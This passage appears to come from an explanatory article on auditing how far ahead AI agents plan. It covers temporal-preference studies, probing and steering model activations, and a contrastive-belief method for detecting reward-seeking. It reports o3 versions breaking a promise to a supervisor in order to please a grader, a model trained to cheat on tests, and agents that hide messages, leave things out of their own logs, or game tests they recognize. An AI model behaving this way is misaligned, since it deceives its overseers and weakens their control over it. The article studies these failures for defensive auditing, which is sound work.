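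They then measured how much the answer changed when the prompt told the model to be future-oriented rather than present-oriented. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before they answer, shifted by close to the full 0.33. None of the other ten did, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model gave scattered answers to the same question.

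The two responsive models also became less patient in an imagined disaster and more patient in the role of a finance minister. A sentence in the prompt can shift a reasoning model's patience across most of the scale, so any discount factor an auditor measures applies only to the model in that context. An agent that writes its own notes and instructions can change that context.

The test also can't distinguish between long horizons. A model prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week if its weekly γ is above 0.983, an effective horizon of 59 weeks. Models with horizons of two years and a century would therefore give the same answer. And since no model receives the money, its answer may reflect a prediction of what a person would say.

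*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's stated patience with its ability to respect a deadline, mainly using Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small 4-billion-parameter model. On a standard questionnaire, language models had discount rates between an eighth and a third of people's. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses half its value after 77 days at the human rate of about 0.013 a day, and after 200 days at 0.005 a day, the upper limit for the models.

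The deadline test offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a requirement that the results arrive within one to five years. Only the smaller sum could meet that deadline, yet the Qwen model chose the larger one 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A model can therefore look patient on a questionnaire but fail to take proper account of time when making a decision.

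### Looking for the horizon inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched for the parts of the Qwen model that produce its time preference. They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect one property from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The best probe, at layer 26 of 36, distinguished short-term from long-term orientation with 99.2% accuracy.

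A successful probe shows that a model holds some information, but the model may not use it. The researchers therefore also copied the activity of single components from one run of the model into another and checked whether its choice changed. The largest effects came from two attention components (which move information between words) in layers 21 and 24, and two other processing blocks in layers 31 and 35. Four methods agreed on layers 17 to 35, but that is more than half of the model, and much of the same region also encodes how reliable a chain of reasoning has been. The search therefore found a broad region involved in the choice but did not isolate a single control for the horizon.

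Next, they tried to steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise a 50% chance to 77%. Steering in one direction produced open-ended answers about urgent fixes, and steering in the other produced answers about strategy. A slightly stronger push made the output worse. Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22, well before the layer where the probe read the preference most accurately.

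In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote sets of sentences that differed only in a date, which ranged from tomorrow to five hundred years away, and found that the models encode how far away the date is on a roughly logarithmic scale. The step from one day to ten days is about as large inside the model as the step from one year to ten years. In every model, this pattern accounted for more than 90% of the variation when averaged over layers.

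One set of sentences describes a family waiting for a birth, and in the last sentence the birth is five hundred years away. A model can understand that sentence and encode the date correctly without planning five centuries ahead. Likewise, a probe on the stock agent would register a long horizon whenever the agent read a ten-year lease.

Gupta and Shenk also ranked each model's attention heads, the units that make up its attention components, by how well they encode the horizon and by how much they affect the output. For sentences that stated the time span, the two top-ten lists shared no heads in six of the seven models and only one in the seventh. A monitor that reads the most informative heads could therefore miss a change in the heads that most affect the model's output.

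Of the two studies, only the Qwen one comes close to finding a horizon that a model acts on, because changing the model's activations changed which option it chose. But that study covers only one small model making single financial choices. *Time in the Residual Stream* shows that models represent a horizon but does not test whether steering it changes their decisions. To show that an agent acts on a horizon, researchers would have to use an internal reading to predict what the agent does later in a long task, and then change those actions by changing the activations.

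### Testing with contrasting beliefs

A capable model may recognize a test and give the answers it thinks the testers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (July 2026) try to avoid this by changing what the model believes before the test begins. They built the method to detect models that pursue their grader's approval, which are hard to tell from well-intentioned ones as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

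The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. For one copy, the documents claim that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. For the other copy, the claims are the other way round. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences, so the copies can't simply imitate. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

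gap = (share of double marks when the grader prefers them) − (share of double marks when users prefer them)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's wishes over the other party's. The documents must describe the two parties' wishes as conflicting because, in early trials that described only one party's wishes, models treated the others as wanting the same.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three models they had each trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The gap it measured was 86 percentage points for a model trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 points for the original model.

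The researchers then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
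|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Models could often state the invented facts when asked but did not recall them during a task, and in some settings this persisted after the researchers adjusted the training. This weakness in the method matters for any audit because a small gap may mean that the model wouldn't act on the grader's preferences even if it recalled them, or only that it didn't recall them.

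Højmark and colleagues suggest that the approach could measure other dispositions. One possibility, which nobody appears to have tried, is to vary what a model believes about when its episode ends. The stock agent could then face the supplier contract, which takes about three weeks to pay off. Like the button that pays now and costs later, it separates agents by which episodes they count. For one copy, the documents would claim that the grader settles the score every night while the owner cares about the whole quarter. For the other, they would claim that the grader adds up the quarter while the owner cares only about each night. The expected choices are:

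| What the agent pursues | Grader counts tonight, owner wants the quarter | Grader counts the quarter, owner wants tonight |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's score | Declines | Accepts |
| The owner's wishes | Accepts | Declines |
| A long-term goal of its own | Accepts | Accepts |
| Tonight's profit, whatever anyone wants | Declines | Declines |

This would reveal whether the agent's horizon depends on where it thinks the episode ends, which its ordinary choices can't show. Both copies would also choose the same way if they had forgotten the documents, so the auditor would have to check that they recalled them during the task. The auditor could then use contracts that take longer to pay off to estimate how far ahead the agent looks. The results would describe only the retrained copies, so the auditor would have to assume that the original behaves the same way.

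### What the records show

Tests cover situations that an auditor has thought of, whereas logs cover what the agent did in its real work. For learners with adjustable horizons, the software can record γ, the weights on each horizon and the length of each subtask. For a language-model agent, the harness can record its plans and everything it sets in motion:

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
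|---|---|---|
| Steps simulated before each order | Lookahead depth | Foresight that training has built into the model |
| Last date in each written plan | How far ahead the agent says it is planning | Aims that it doesn't write down |
| Notes, standing orders and scheduled sessions | How long its work will continue | Messages hidden in ordinary stock records |
| When and why it ends each job | Whether it keeps jobs open longer than they need | What it would do if it earned more by continuing |

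The owner can compare the last date in the agent's plan with the last date on which anything the agent created will still be running. If the plan ends on Friday but a standing order runs until next June, the owner can ask why the order outlasts the plan. The harness should log both dates, because an agent that keeps its own logs could leave things out.

Written plans are the least complete of these records. Paglieri and colleagues' results suggest that an agent may write less without planning less. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, which were designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without writing about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected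 signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

Logs can also make an agent's horizon look shorter than it is when the agent has had no reason to act on a long one. If a stock agent has never received an offer like the supplier contract, its logs will show no sign of long-term planning, whatever its γ.

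### A combined audit

No standard audit of an agent's horizon seems to exist, but the available methods suggest what one would contain. The optimization horizon needs no inference, because the developer can read it from the training code, including any outer loop that selects among agents. The other checks differ in cost, so they would run at different intervals:

| What to check | How often |
|---|---|
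| Which actions share a reward, when the score becomes final and what outer loops select for | Before training and after every change to it |
| Logged depths, plans, standing orders and stopping decisions | Continuously, with an alert for anything that runs past the permitted date |
| Choices at several delays, with certain and uncertain rewards | At regular points in training, and whenever the prompt, memory or tools change |
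| Contrasting beliefs about the grader and the end of the episode | Early, midway and late in training, because each test requires two new copies |
| Probes, and tests of whether the components they read affect choices | For every new model, because the relevant components may move |

The results may differ without contradicting each other. An agent that values the distant future but rarely needs to plan for it in writing may write short plans and still make patient choices. An owner who wants to keep the horizon below a limit should act on the longest horizon that any check reveals until someone can explain the difference. Auditors should also mix some test choices into ordinary work, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested.

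*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, calls for audits of models during training as well as after release. With o3, for example, an audit of the early version alone would have found only a small gap.

How often to repeat the tests depends on how fast the horizon can change. The stock agent accepts the supplier contract once its effective horizon passes about 21 days. If the horizon starts at 10 days and training can double it every two weeks, it could pass that point on about the fifteenth day. A monthly audit would come too late. With weekly audits, the owner would see a horizon of 14 days after the first week and 20 after the second, which leaves one day to intervene.
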